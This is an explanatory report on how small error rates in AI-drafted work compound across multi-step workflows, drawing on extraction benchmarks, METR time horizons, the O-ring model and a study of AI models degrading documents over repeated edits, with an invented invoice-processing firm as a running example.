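# Error propagation in human-AI workflows: how mostly correct AI output turns into production failures

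## What does "80 percent done by AI" mean?

Error propagation occurs when a defect in one step of a job causes wrong results in later steps. Computer engineers have worked on it for decades, but it now matters well beyond computing because in much office work, an AI system writes a draft, a person checks it, and other people, programs or customers act on it. The draft may be program code, a court filing or the record of a supplier's bill. A *workflow* is the sequence of steps that turns a request into a result someone relies on, and the *reviewer* is the person who must check or approve the AI output before anyone uses it.

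People often say that the AI does 80 percent of the work and a person does the rest. This can mean that 80 percent of the work is finished, that 80 percent of the parts are right, or that 80 percent of the finished items are right. A draft can meet one of these descriptions and fall far short of another.

### Work, parts and finished items

What "80 percent done" means depends on what is being counted. In *Beyond Vibe Coding* (2025), a book on programming with AI, Addy Osmani counts requirements and writes that many developers find an AI assistant's first attempt covers roughly 70 percent of them. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* (2026), Osmani quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was counting labour. Within weeks, Karpathy had gone from writing about 80 percent of his code himself, with autocomplete, to leaving 80 percent to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to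 carry out a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. Neither number measures how much of the resulting program works correctly.

*Local accuracy* is the share of single steps or parts that are right, each judged by itself. *End-to-end reliability* is the share of finished results that are right when someone uses them. The same local accuracy can produce very different end-to-end reliability, depending on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 100 forms have ten fields each, and 80 percent of the 1,000 fields are right. If the 200 wrong fields are all on 20 forms, the other 80 forms have no errors. If every form has two wrong fields, no form is free of errors. If each field goes wrong independently of the others, about 11 forms have no errors, by a multiplication that the next section explains.

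Published accuracy figures leave the same uncertainty. *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) tested how well a language model read 40 invoices and reports accuracy of 90 percent for the invoice number, 80 percent for the date, 80 percent for the IBAN (the international bank account number) and 83 percent for the seller. With these figures, all four fields could be right on 80 percent of the invoices or on only a third of them, which matters to anyone using the output to pay suppliers.

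Two tests give both measures. *RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,356 questions about 581 documents, mostly real ones such as mortgage papers, insurance forms and commercial invoices. It counts a question as right only if every field in the answer is right. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 synthetic documents designed to be hard, and counts the documents in which a system got every value right.

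| System | Test | Parts right | Wholes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joshi and colleagues | 93.0% | 87.1% |
| Azure Document Intelligence | Joshi and colleagues | 89.1% | 79.6% |
| Amazon Textract | Joshi and colleagues | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in Codex | Zhang and colleagues | 96.3% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code | Zhang and colleagues | 93.1% | 61% |
| Pulse | Zhang and colleagues | 72.1% | 19% |

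(For the synthetic documents, "parts right" is an F1 score: twice the number of correct values, divided by the number of values the system returned plus the number it should have returned. Missing values and surplus values both lower it.)

The gap is modest in the upper half of the table partly because the questions have fewer than three answer fields each on average, or 3,742 in total. Even so, Joshi and colleagues conclude that field averages "can overstate end-to-end reliability". The synthetic documents hold from a few dozen to several thousand values, and accuracy on individual values becomes a poor guide to whether a whole document is correct. The best version of LlamaExtract, a commercial extraction service, scored 99.7 percent on documents with special interpretation rules but got only 36 percent of them perfect. On documents with custom terminology, it scored 99.5 percent and got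 86 percent perfect. The documents with interpretation rules are about five times as large on average, so each has more values that could be wrong.

But the errors clearly cluster. If they were independent at these rates, almost none of the 100 documents would have been perfect, but the two leading systems completed about 60 without error. Zhang and colleagues show that errors cluster because one mistake can make many fields wrong. In a mock hotel statement, a rule on page 22 reclassifies every company booking for 11 or more clients, and a system that misses the rule gets 27 of 168 fields wrong. In a mock broadcasting report, missing a cap on one row makes 21 of 35 fields wrong, because so many totals depend on that row.

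Both tests come from companies that sell one or more of the systems they compared. LlamaIndex ran the test on synthetic documents, and Extend ran the one on mostly real documents, in which its own product came first. LlamaIndex also chose its documents partly because pilot systems failed on them, so its 61 percent does not predict results on ordinary paperwork, as the paper acknowledges. The difference between the two columns holds up despite these objections and appears for every system in the table.

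The share of finished items that are correct comes closest to what a user cares about. But as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. It also cannot distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file. If the failing 20 percent are all invoices in foreign currency, a firm can send those to a person and let the others through, but if any invoice could be wrong, someone has to check them all.

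### A firm with 1,000 invoices a week

This report uses one example throughout, with an invented firm and invented numbers. The firm receives 1,000 supplier invoices a week. An AI system reads each invoice, assigns it to an account in the firm's books, matches it to the purchase order and prepares the payment. A clerk approves the payment and the bank sends the money.

*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 550 billion invoices a year worldwide. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) found that an AI extraction tool got 94 percent of all fields right and 91 percent of those in the line items, the rows that list what the supplier delivered.

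A *defect* is something wrong in a piece of work, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose 200 of the firm's 1,000 prepared payments contain at least one defect, so 80 percent are right when they reach the clerk. The clerk finds 150 of the 200, so the *catch rate*, the share of defective items that a check finds, is 75 percent. The other 50 are *escapes*, defective items that pass every check and get used. If the clerk corrects all 150 and spoils none of the good ones, 950 payments are right when the bank acts on them, and end-to-end reliability is 95 percent.

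Some escapes are harmless. A misspelled contact name may sit in the records for years without causing trouble, but a wrong bank account number sends the money to a stranger. *Production* is the live setting where results have real effects, here the bank transfers and the firm's accounts. A *production failure* is harm or breakdown there that an escape causes. Suppose 10 of the 50 escapes cause production failures.

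The firm can count the 150 corrections on the day, but not the 50 escapes, because nobody noticed them. A manager who relied only on the clerk's corrections would conclude that the AI's output was 85 percent correct and the approved payments 100 percent correct. To estimate the real catch rate, the firm would have to recheck a sample of approved payments or wait for suppliers to complain.

Automatic checks also miss some errors. *Invoice Information Extraction* tested whether net amount, tax and rounding add up to the gross amount, and the tool's output passed 93 percent of such consistency checks. These checks can catch a misread total but not a payment to the wrong supplier.

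The two ways of being wrong about an invoice also differ in severity. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), on the automatic approval of financial documents, treats approving a wrong value without review as a financial or compliance error, and sending a correct value to a person as only a small loss of efficiency. On that view, the firm should ask how many invoices it can approve without review while keeping the errors among them below an acceptable limit, rather than ask about average accuracy.

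### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the field concerned with whether people can justifiably trust the service a computer system delivers, has more precise terms for this. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

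Suppose the invoice firm's instructions to its AI system do not mention credit notes, which suppliers issue to reduce what a customer owes. That omission is a fault. For weeks no credit note arrives, so the fault has no effect, and engineers would call it *dormant*. Then a supplier sends a credit note for €400, and the AI system records it as €400 to pay. The wrong record is an error, which is *latent* until it is detected. If the firm pays the €400 instead of deducting it, the result is a failure: the firm overpays by €800. If the clerk corrects the record before payment, no failure occurs, but the fault remains in the instructions and the next credit note will cause the same error.

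Many errors never become failures. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether one does depends on two things: redundancy, and whether anything uses the wrong part of the state. Redundancy is any second source or safeguard that stops the error, and it need not be deliberate. A colleague who happens to phone the supplier that week may do as well as a formal check. As for use, an incorrect due date does no harm on an invoice that the firm has already paid. Counting wrong fields can therefore overstate the damage, but counting only failures can miss faults that may cause one later.

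The same vocabulary describes propagation precisely. When the reading step hands over the wrong amount, that step has failed, even though the firm as a whole has not yet done anything wrong. The matching step receives that failure as an external fault, which produces a new error there. The word "defect" covers both the failure and the fault. Avižienis and colleagues also use the term *coverage*, which is nearly equivalent to catch rate, for the probability that a safeguard works, given that there is something for it to work on.

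According to the paper, a system can comply with its written specification and still give its users something unacceptable, because the specification left out what they needed. This distinction is important for AI drafts, and the AI system in the example did nothing that its instructions forbade. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, according to the paper, and may disagree about whether it was a failure at all.

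### Why the remaining part is often the hardest

Programmers know the observation as the "70 percent problem". *The 70% problem*, a December 2024 essay by Osmani, described people without engineering training who got 70 percent of the way to a working program surprisingly fast and then got stuck. They would ask the AI to fix a small bug, the fix would break something else, and repairing that would create two more problems. Osmani took the figure from a post by Peter Yang, a non-engineer, about his own attempts.

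A shorter piece by Osmani, also called *The 70% Problem*, lists what tends to be left over: a function that receives no value where it expected an empty list, two operations that collide only under heavy traffic, a security hole in plausible-looking code, and the integration of a new module with the rest of the system. He estimates that this last 30 percent takes longer than the first 70, which means that a program meeting 70 percent of its requirements still needs more than half of the total development time.

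In January 2026 Osmani revised his estimate of the AI's share to 80 percent or more for new personal projects, though he found large existing applications very different. The mistakes had also changed, from faulty syntax to wrong assumptions that an agent then built whole features on. He thought the gap between a prototype and production software was narrowing but had not closed. These are a practitioner's impressions, and the percentages are not measurements.

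Research on document reading supports the general pattern that difficulty is concentrated in particular kinds of material. Azure's service got 93.7 percent of fields right on the mortgage forms that Joshi and colleagues collected, and 76.7 percent on the medical forms, where handwriting and grids of checkboxes are common. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* found that layout was the main determinant of how hard a Spanish electricity bill was to read. This suggests that the invoice firm's 800 easy invoices come largely from regular suppliers with tidy templates, and that the difficult ones come from unusual suppliers.

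Other trouble comes from unwritten requirements. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) reports on two applications that extract data from text. In both, human reviewers found problems with how people had defined or interpreted the fields. A more accurate model does not fix such problems. If the firm's clerks have always booked repairs under one account and improvements under another, but no document explains how to tell them apart, the AI system has to guess.

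The draft's fit with other systems is even harder to judge from the draft alone. For example, an AI system might correctly copy an invoice number as "00417" while the accounting program stores the same number as "417". The program would then fail to detect a duplicate, and the firm would pay the bill twice.

The word "hardest" can mislead, though. An AI system finishes what is easy for it, so whatever it leaves will look hard by comparison, even if the task has no difficult core. The remainder also differs from one system to the next. No system that Zhang and colleagues tested got more than 61 of the 100 documents perfect, but for 84 of them, at least one of the three leading systems succeeded, and for 91, at least one of all 18 did. The study did not measure how well people would do, and a clerk with some experience might find a credit note the easiest document to process.

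## How do small error rates combine across a workflow?

Suppose the invoice firm's AI system performs each of its four steps correctly on 95 percent of invoices. It reads 950 of the week's 1,000 invoices correctly. It assigns about 902 of those to the right account, matches about 857 of those to the right purchase order, and pays about 815 of those correctly. The other 185 or so invoices contain at least one error, although no single step goes wrong on more than 50.

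If a job has *n* steps that must all be right, each step is right with probability *p* regardless of the others, and nobody corrects errors along the way, the probabilities multiply and the whole job is right with probability *p*ⁿ. For the four steps here, each 95 percent accurate, that is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 percent. If the steps have different accuracies, the firm multiplies those instead. The same rule gives the 11 error-free forms in the previous section, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.107.

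When error rates are small, their sum is close to the share of invoices with at least one error. Four steps at 5 percent each add up to 20 percent, slightly more than the true 18.5 percent because the sum counts an invoice with two errors twice.

The rule can also be used to find how accurate each step must be. For a job of *n* steps to be right with probability *s*, each step has to be right with probability *s* to the power 1/*n*. A ten-step job that should succeed 90 percent of the time needs about 98.95 percent accuracy at every step, which allows only about one error in a hundred per step.

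### How long a run can last

Solving the same equation for the number of steps gives the longest run an AI system can manage at the success rate *s* that the user requires. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this the horizon length, *H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

| Each step right | Ten steps all right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
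| 95% | 59.9% | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 693 | 223 |

Sinha and colleagues point out an optimistic reading of this mathematics, which people usually cite as bad news. Raising step accuracy from 80 to 80.5 percent adds about a tenth of a step to the length of run that succeeds half the time. Raising it from 99 to 99.5 percent increases that length from 69 steps to 138. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate doubles the run length. A test of short questions would record the second improvement as half a percentage point, which might give the impression that progress had stalled.

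The formula leaves out the resources needed to halve the error rate, which Coveney and Succi (2025) argue are prohibitive in *The wall confronting large language models*. In their view, the scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to its size and training, severely limit how far language models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions, and raising their reliability to scientific standards is "intractable by any reasonable measure". Their argument is theoretical, and measurements discussed below show large falls in error rates over several years, though at success rates far below what science or bookkeeping demands.

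### What happens when the assumptions fail

The product rule assumes that errors are independent, the error rate is constant, nobody corrects errors, and every step is necessary. Few real workflows meet all four conditions.

The product rule assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Each of the firm's four steps gets 50 of the 1,000 invoices wrong. If all four get the same 50 wrong, 950 payments are right. If no two steps get the same invoice wrong, 800 are right. Every other pattern of errors gives a result within that range, and independence gives 815, which is close to the bottom. So for a short workflow whose steps have low error rates, the product rule gives nearly the worst case.

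Errors tend to fall on the same invoices, because an invoice that is hard to read is often hard to match as well. Suppose the AI system gets each step right 99 percent of the time on 800 invoices from regular suppliers and 79 percent of the time on 200 from unusual suppliers. Average step accuracy is still 95 percent, but after four steps 846 payments come out right, compared with 815 under the product rule. The gap widens in longer workflows. After 20 steps, 656 payments come out right, compared with 358 under the product rule.

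If the error rate changes from step to step, the workflow's success rate can rise or fall. Suppose the first step has a 1 percent error rate. If the rate rises by one percentage point with each later step, a ten-step workflow succeeds 57 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if the rate stays at 1 percent. If the rate instead falls by a tenth of a point per step, the workflow succeeds about 95 percent of the time. In both cases, using the average error rate for all ten steps gives almost the same result as using the true rates, so the main danger is extrapolating from the first few steps. Sinha and colleagues found that some AI models do get worse as their own mistakes accumulate in their context, and the next section describes those experiments.

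Correction usually helps a great deal. If a check after every step repairs half of the errors, step accuracy rises from 95 to 97.5 percent and the firm ends with 904 correct payments. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous AI, notes that prompting AI models to reconsider their answers can spoil correct ones. If the firm's check repairs half of the errors but also spoils 3 percent of the correct results, only 803 payments are correct, fewer than with no check. The check does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 2.6 percent of correct results. This threshold is low because each step produces 19 correct results for every wrong one.

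The last assumption is that every step is necessary. A payment can reach the right supplier even if the firm books it under the wrong account, so only three steps affect the supplier, and 857 payments are right by that measure. A backup also increases the number of correct payments. Suppose the AI system can match an invoice by either order number or delivery note. If each method fails on 5 percent of invoices, independently of the other, both fail on only 0.25 percent. But people can easily overlook necessary steps. If the firm also has to convert currencies and check for duplicates, each at 95 percent accuracy, the number of correct payments falls to 735.

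### LeCun's argument against language models

The best-known use of the product rule in AI is an argument by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He presented it at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irreversibly outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct.

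*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in which LeCun acknowledged that the argument relies on a strong assumption, that errors are independent. Fridman asked whether the training data might pull the text back towards the truth, which Sawtell-Rickson considers a reasonable rebuttal. A contributor to *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disputes a different step, arguing that generated text may well drift away from the text a model learned from, but is not necessarily incoherent or false as a result.

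The calculation also depends on what counts as a step. Most tokens in an answer have little effect on whether it is correct, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens determine correctness, and the model gets each of those right 99.5 percent of the time, the answer is right about 90 percent of the time. LeCun's exponent would then be 20 rather than 1,000, and the pessimistic conclusion would not hold for answers of ordinary length.

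An external checker can further weaken the argument that errors compound exponentially. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) describes hard checkers such as the one in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's checker accepts or rejects each step, so the AI system can retry rejected steps. Suppose each attempt is right 95 percent of the time, the checker never errs, and the system gets three independent attempts at each step. Then all 100 steps of a task would succeed about 99 percent of the time. With one attempt per step and no checker, they would all succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

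So LeCun's formula is correct for a process that cannot recover from an error, and the dispute is over how well language models fit that description. The invoice firm can correct a misread total at any time before payment, but it may not be able to get back money the bank has already sent to a stranger.

### A measured step in three clinics

In *GraphFlow*, Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) report a measured success rate for software that their company, MedFlow, ran at three clinical sites during 2025. The software ran one workflow for each of 8,728 patients. A run counted as complete if the software's first call to the health-record system created an order, and 97.08 percent of runs met that standard. If a workflow needed five such calls, and each succeeded independently at that rate, about 86 percent of runs would succeed. With ten calls, about 74 percent would.

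Morris and colleagues make clear that the 74 percent is an illustration, since nobody observed ten calls in a row. The 97.08 percent also doesn't measure an AI system's accuracy. The failures came mostly from staff who lacked permission to place orders in a particular department, and from duplicated or deleted patient records.

The differences between sites are a good reason to doubt that calls fail independently. The success rate was 98.96 percent at a telemedicine practice, 100 percent at a family practice with only 102 runs, and 88.90 percent at a site inside a large organisation with complicated permissions. Applying the product rule to each site and then averaging over the runs gives a success rate of 79 percent for ten calls instead of 74. Even that is probably too low if the calls are alike, because a doctor without permission to place orders will fail every call, while a doctor whose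 first call succeeds will probably succeed at the rest. In the extreme case, where the first call determines the result of the other nine, the success rate for ten calls is the same as for one, 97 percent. But a workflow that contacts ten different systems, each with its own permissions, could do much worse.

### Testing the constant rate on METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has the largest public dataset on how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success, and its 80 percent horizon is defined the same way. A "two-hour horizon"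 therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the agent typically finishes several times faster.

METR counts a task as long only if it cannot be split into independent pieces. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The firm's 1,000 weekly invoices are likewise separate short tasks, because one bad payment does not affect the others.

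Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the product rule to these data, using minutes of human work instead of steps. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50 percent horizon is its half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80 percent horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times as long as the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon would be about a seventieth as long.

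The first data fitted a constant error rate reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. METR's March 2026 figures for the same model, cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, were about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Claude Opus 4.5 fitted much less well. Its 50 percent horizon on METR's older task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant rate would put its 80 percent horizon at 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. This ratio is rough, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an interval for the 50 percent horizon from under two hours to more than 21 hours.

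Later work suggests that the ratio is usually below a third, though not always by so much. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted the curves for 20 AI models on METR's newer, larger suite, and 19 of the curves imply a ratio of a quarter or less. On the older suite, 15 of 32 models had ratios above a quarter, including GPT-5, at about 0.29.

These ratios depend on how the analyst fits the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that results are becoming more sensitive to these choices as agents run out of difficult tasks, and that fixing one mistake cut recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The newest systems are also hard to measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

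### Why the 80 percent horizon is so short

A ratio below a third does not necessarily mean that the constant rate is wrong for any particular task. Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human work, and that averaging across tasks would then distort the curve.

An agent might face two kinds of task in equal numbers, with a half-life of ten hours on the easy kind and 20 minutes on the hard kind. At a task length of 14 minutes, it succeeds on 98 percent of the easy tasks and 62 percent of the hard ones, which averages to 80 percent. At 73 minutes, it succeeds on 92 percent of the easy tasks and 8 percent of the hard ones, which averages to 50 percent. The ratio of the two lengths is 0.19, even though the agent's failure rate on each task stays constant over time. The hard tasks pull the average down early, and once the agent fails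 nearly all of them, any further decline comes mostly from the easy tasks and is slow.

METR's data contain clear signs of such a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. If the chance of success depended only on the task's length and the attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. They also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally difficult for AI systems, so human time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range, where many 80 percent horizons fall.

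A competing explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Ord adopted it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), giving up the constant failure rate after a reanalysis of METR's data persuaded him. The reanalysis fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the failure rate rises or falls. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and anything lower means a falling one. The estimate was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80 percent horizon would be only 15 percent as long as the 50 percent horizon.

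But METR's curve is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Zhao proves that whenever the ratio on METR's type of curve is a quarter or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates would produce exactly the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative, and when Zhao used them, no AI model's failure rate clearly fell during a task. For the five leading models on the older suite, the rate seemed to rise. This analysis relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as independence between attempts, and on the newer suite the effect vanished when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. There is direct evidence for mixed difficulty, but a falling failure rate is so far only one possible explanation of the curve.

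If the failures are concentrated in hard tasks that people can recognise in advance, a firm can keep those for its staff and trust the AI system with much longer tasks than its 80 percent horizon suggests. Without such sorting, the length of task that an agent completes 99 percent of the time is very uncertain. Ord notes that it is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's type of curve, and that neither curve fits the data better. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

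The horizons are evidence against the strongest form of Coveney and Succi's pessimism. On the newer suite, the 50 percent horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in under three years. If each model's failure rate is constant, the chance of failure per minute of human work fell about 90-fold, or about 70-fold after allowing for METR's March 2026 correction. The scaling laws did not prevent this improvement, but it does not show what the last step to 99.9 percent would require.

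### The O-ring model

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) applies the product rule to economic production. Kremer named his model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, making a product takes *n* tasks, each done by one worker. A worker's quality, *q*, is the share of its full value that the product keeps, on average, after that worker's task. Expected output is proportional to all the *q*'s multiplied together, and a firm cannot make up for a careless worker by hiring a second one.

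Because *q* measures value, the model does not require every error to be fatal. A worker whose only errors are misspelled contact names would still have a *q* close to 1. But the model shares the product rule's other weakness, which is that later workers never repair earlier workers' mistakes.

Kremer's main result is that good workers add the most when they work with other good workers. If two workers with a *q* of 0.9 form one team and two with a *q* of 0.6 form another, the teams produce 0.81 and 0.36 of a full product, or 1.17 in total. If each good worker joins a weaker one instead, each team produces 0.54, or 1.08 in total. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work in the same firms, and why modest differences in skill can go with very large differences in income between countries.

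The model implies that adding a weak AI step causes more new failures in a reliable workflow than in an unreliable one. Suppose the invoice firm replaces a step that is right 99 percent of the time with a faster AI step that is right 90 percent of the time. If its other three steps are each right 99 percent of the time, it makes about 87 fewer correct payments per 1,000 invoices. If they are each right only 80 percent of the time, it makes about 46 fewer, because many of the invoices that the AI step gets wrong would have failed anyway.

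## How well do AI systems hold up over long chains of steps?

The product rule predicts how often a long job will succeed if every step carries the same risk. Researchers have begun to test AI systems on long jobs and have found that errors compound, but not at the steady rate the rule assumes.

### Twenty edits to one file

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 AI models on long editing jobs. Its test, DELEGATE-52, built at Microsoft Research, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and related documents that the tasks do not require.

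Scoring an edited document normally takes an expert who knows what the right result looks like. Laban and colleagues avoided the need for one by making every edit reversible. In one example, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference in content is damage. A full run is ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, with no corrections along the way.

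After each round trip, a program specific to the document's field compares the document with the original and scores their similarity from 0 to 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40 percent of the score, and the tips count for 20 percent. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

All 19 models damaged the documents, losing half of the content on average by the end. The table shows six of the models. The fourth column shows what the score would be if every round trip damaged the document by the same proportion as the first. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

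| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | If the first loss compounded | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 0 | 96% |

A model could score 100 on this test by returning the file unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits, and in 94 percent of them the tested model had tried to follow at least part of the instruction. But in about one edit in six it had followed only part, which makes the file easier to restore, so the scores may be slightly too high. A perfect score also doesn't prove that the first edit was right, because the test scores only the restored file.

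### Why the losses did not simply compound

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip and 71.5 after ten. If every round trip had reduced the score by the same proportion as the first, the score after ten would have been about 56. All 19 models did better than this calculation predicts.

The calculation is wrong partly because it treats a similarity score as a probability. A score of 94.3 means that, on average, 94.3 percent of the content survived. Every file could have lost about 6 percent, or one file in 18 could have been completely destroyed and the rest untouched. Neither the score nor its tenth power gives the share of files that are safe to use. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a test of edits to office files, reports both a score and a strict pass or fail. On each of the first four easy tasks, the coding agent Codex scored 90 out of 100 and failed.

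A mix of files that degrade easily and files that don't would also keep the average up, as the easy tasks did on METR's curves. If half of the files lost nothing and the other half lost 11.4 percent of their remaining content on every round trip, the average would be 94.3 after one round trip and 65 after ten.

Most environments had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the runs reused some of them, which also improved the results. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 ended at about 87 when it repeated a single edit ten times and at about 67 when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues conclude that each new kind of edit introduces its own errors, and they expect the results would have been worse without any repetition.

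The last column of the table contains probabilities, so the product rule applies to it more directly. In the first round trip, 13.9 percent of GPT-5.4's runs dropped by 10 points or more. If that risk stayed constant, 22 percent of runs would get through all ten round trips without such a drop, but 45 percent did. The product rule was too pessimistic again, but a manager who saw only the average of 71.5 would not guess that more than half of the runs had lost at least 10 points in a single round trip.

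### A few large failures

A model restored the file almost perfectly in many round trips, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large drops account for 81 percent of the content GPT-5.4 lost, and for 80 to 98 percent across the 19 models. According to Laban and colleagues, the better models made about as many small errors as the others, but their large failures came later and in fewer runs.

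A good start is therefore weak evidence that later steps will be correct. Suppose the invoice firm lets its AI system maintain the supplier list, which contains names, addresses and bank account numbers. After nine updates without errors, a clerk might reasonably stop checking, but the tenth could still corrupt the account numbers of a fifth of the suppliers.

The kind of damage also affects whether anyone notices it. Deletions are easier to spot than altered content, since a supplier list that has lost 50 entries is visibly shorter, while one with 50 wrong account numbers looks the same as before. Laban and colleagues counted the items in each document before and after, and treated any shortfall as deletion and the remaining damage as altered content. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the damage from the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus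 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The contrast between weak and strong models may be smaller than these figures suggest. When they labelled individual failures instead of counting items, deletion made up 43 percent of GPT-4o's failures and 28 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's.

A second AI model might not notice the altered content. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely pairs of documents matched in meaning. For pairs of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores. It tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked much like the originals.

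Short tests do not always predict long ones, according to the paper. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but ended 16 points apart. This pair is unusual, though. The top five and bottom three models were the same after 20 edits as after two, and the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.97. A firm could use a short test to choose between models, but would learn little from it about how much damage to expect.

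Longer documents and the presence of unneeded ones also made the damage worse. In a separate test of document length, GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on those of about 10,000. In the main test, removing the unneeded documents raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Both effects were small after two edits and grew over the run. When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 edits, the losses slowed but never stopped, and GPT-5.4 fell to about 59.

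### Better tools and better models

In the main test, a model had to write out the whole file again for every edit, which gave it many chances to change something by accident. A person would change only what needed changing. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four OpenAI models simple tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average and by 3 points for GPT-5.4.

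They suggest two reasons: working with tools puts two to five times as much text in the model's context, and the models mostly used the tools to write out whole files anyway. GPT-5.4 used code for 45 percent of its edits, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4.1, so stronger models may benefit more from tools as they edit with code more often.

The tools were also basic, as the paper says. After the paper attracted attention, the researchers replied in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They call DELEGATE-52 a stress test and write that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of such systems.

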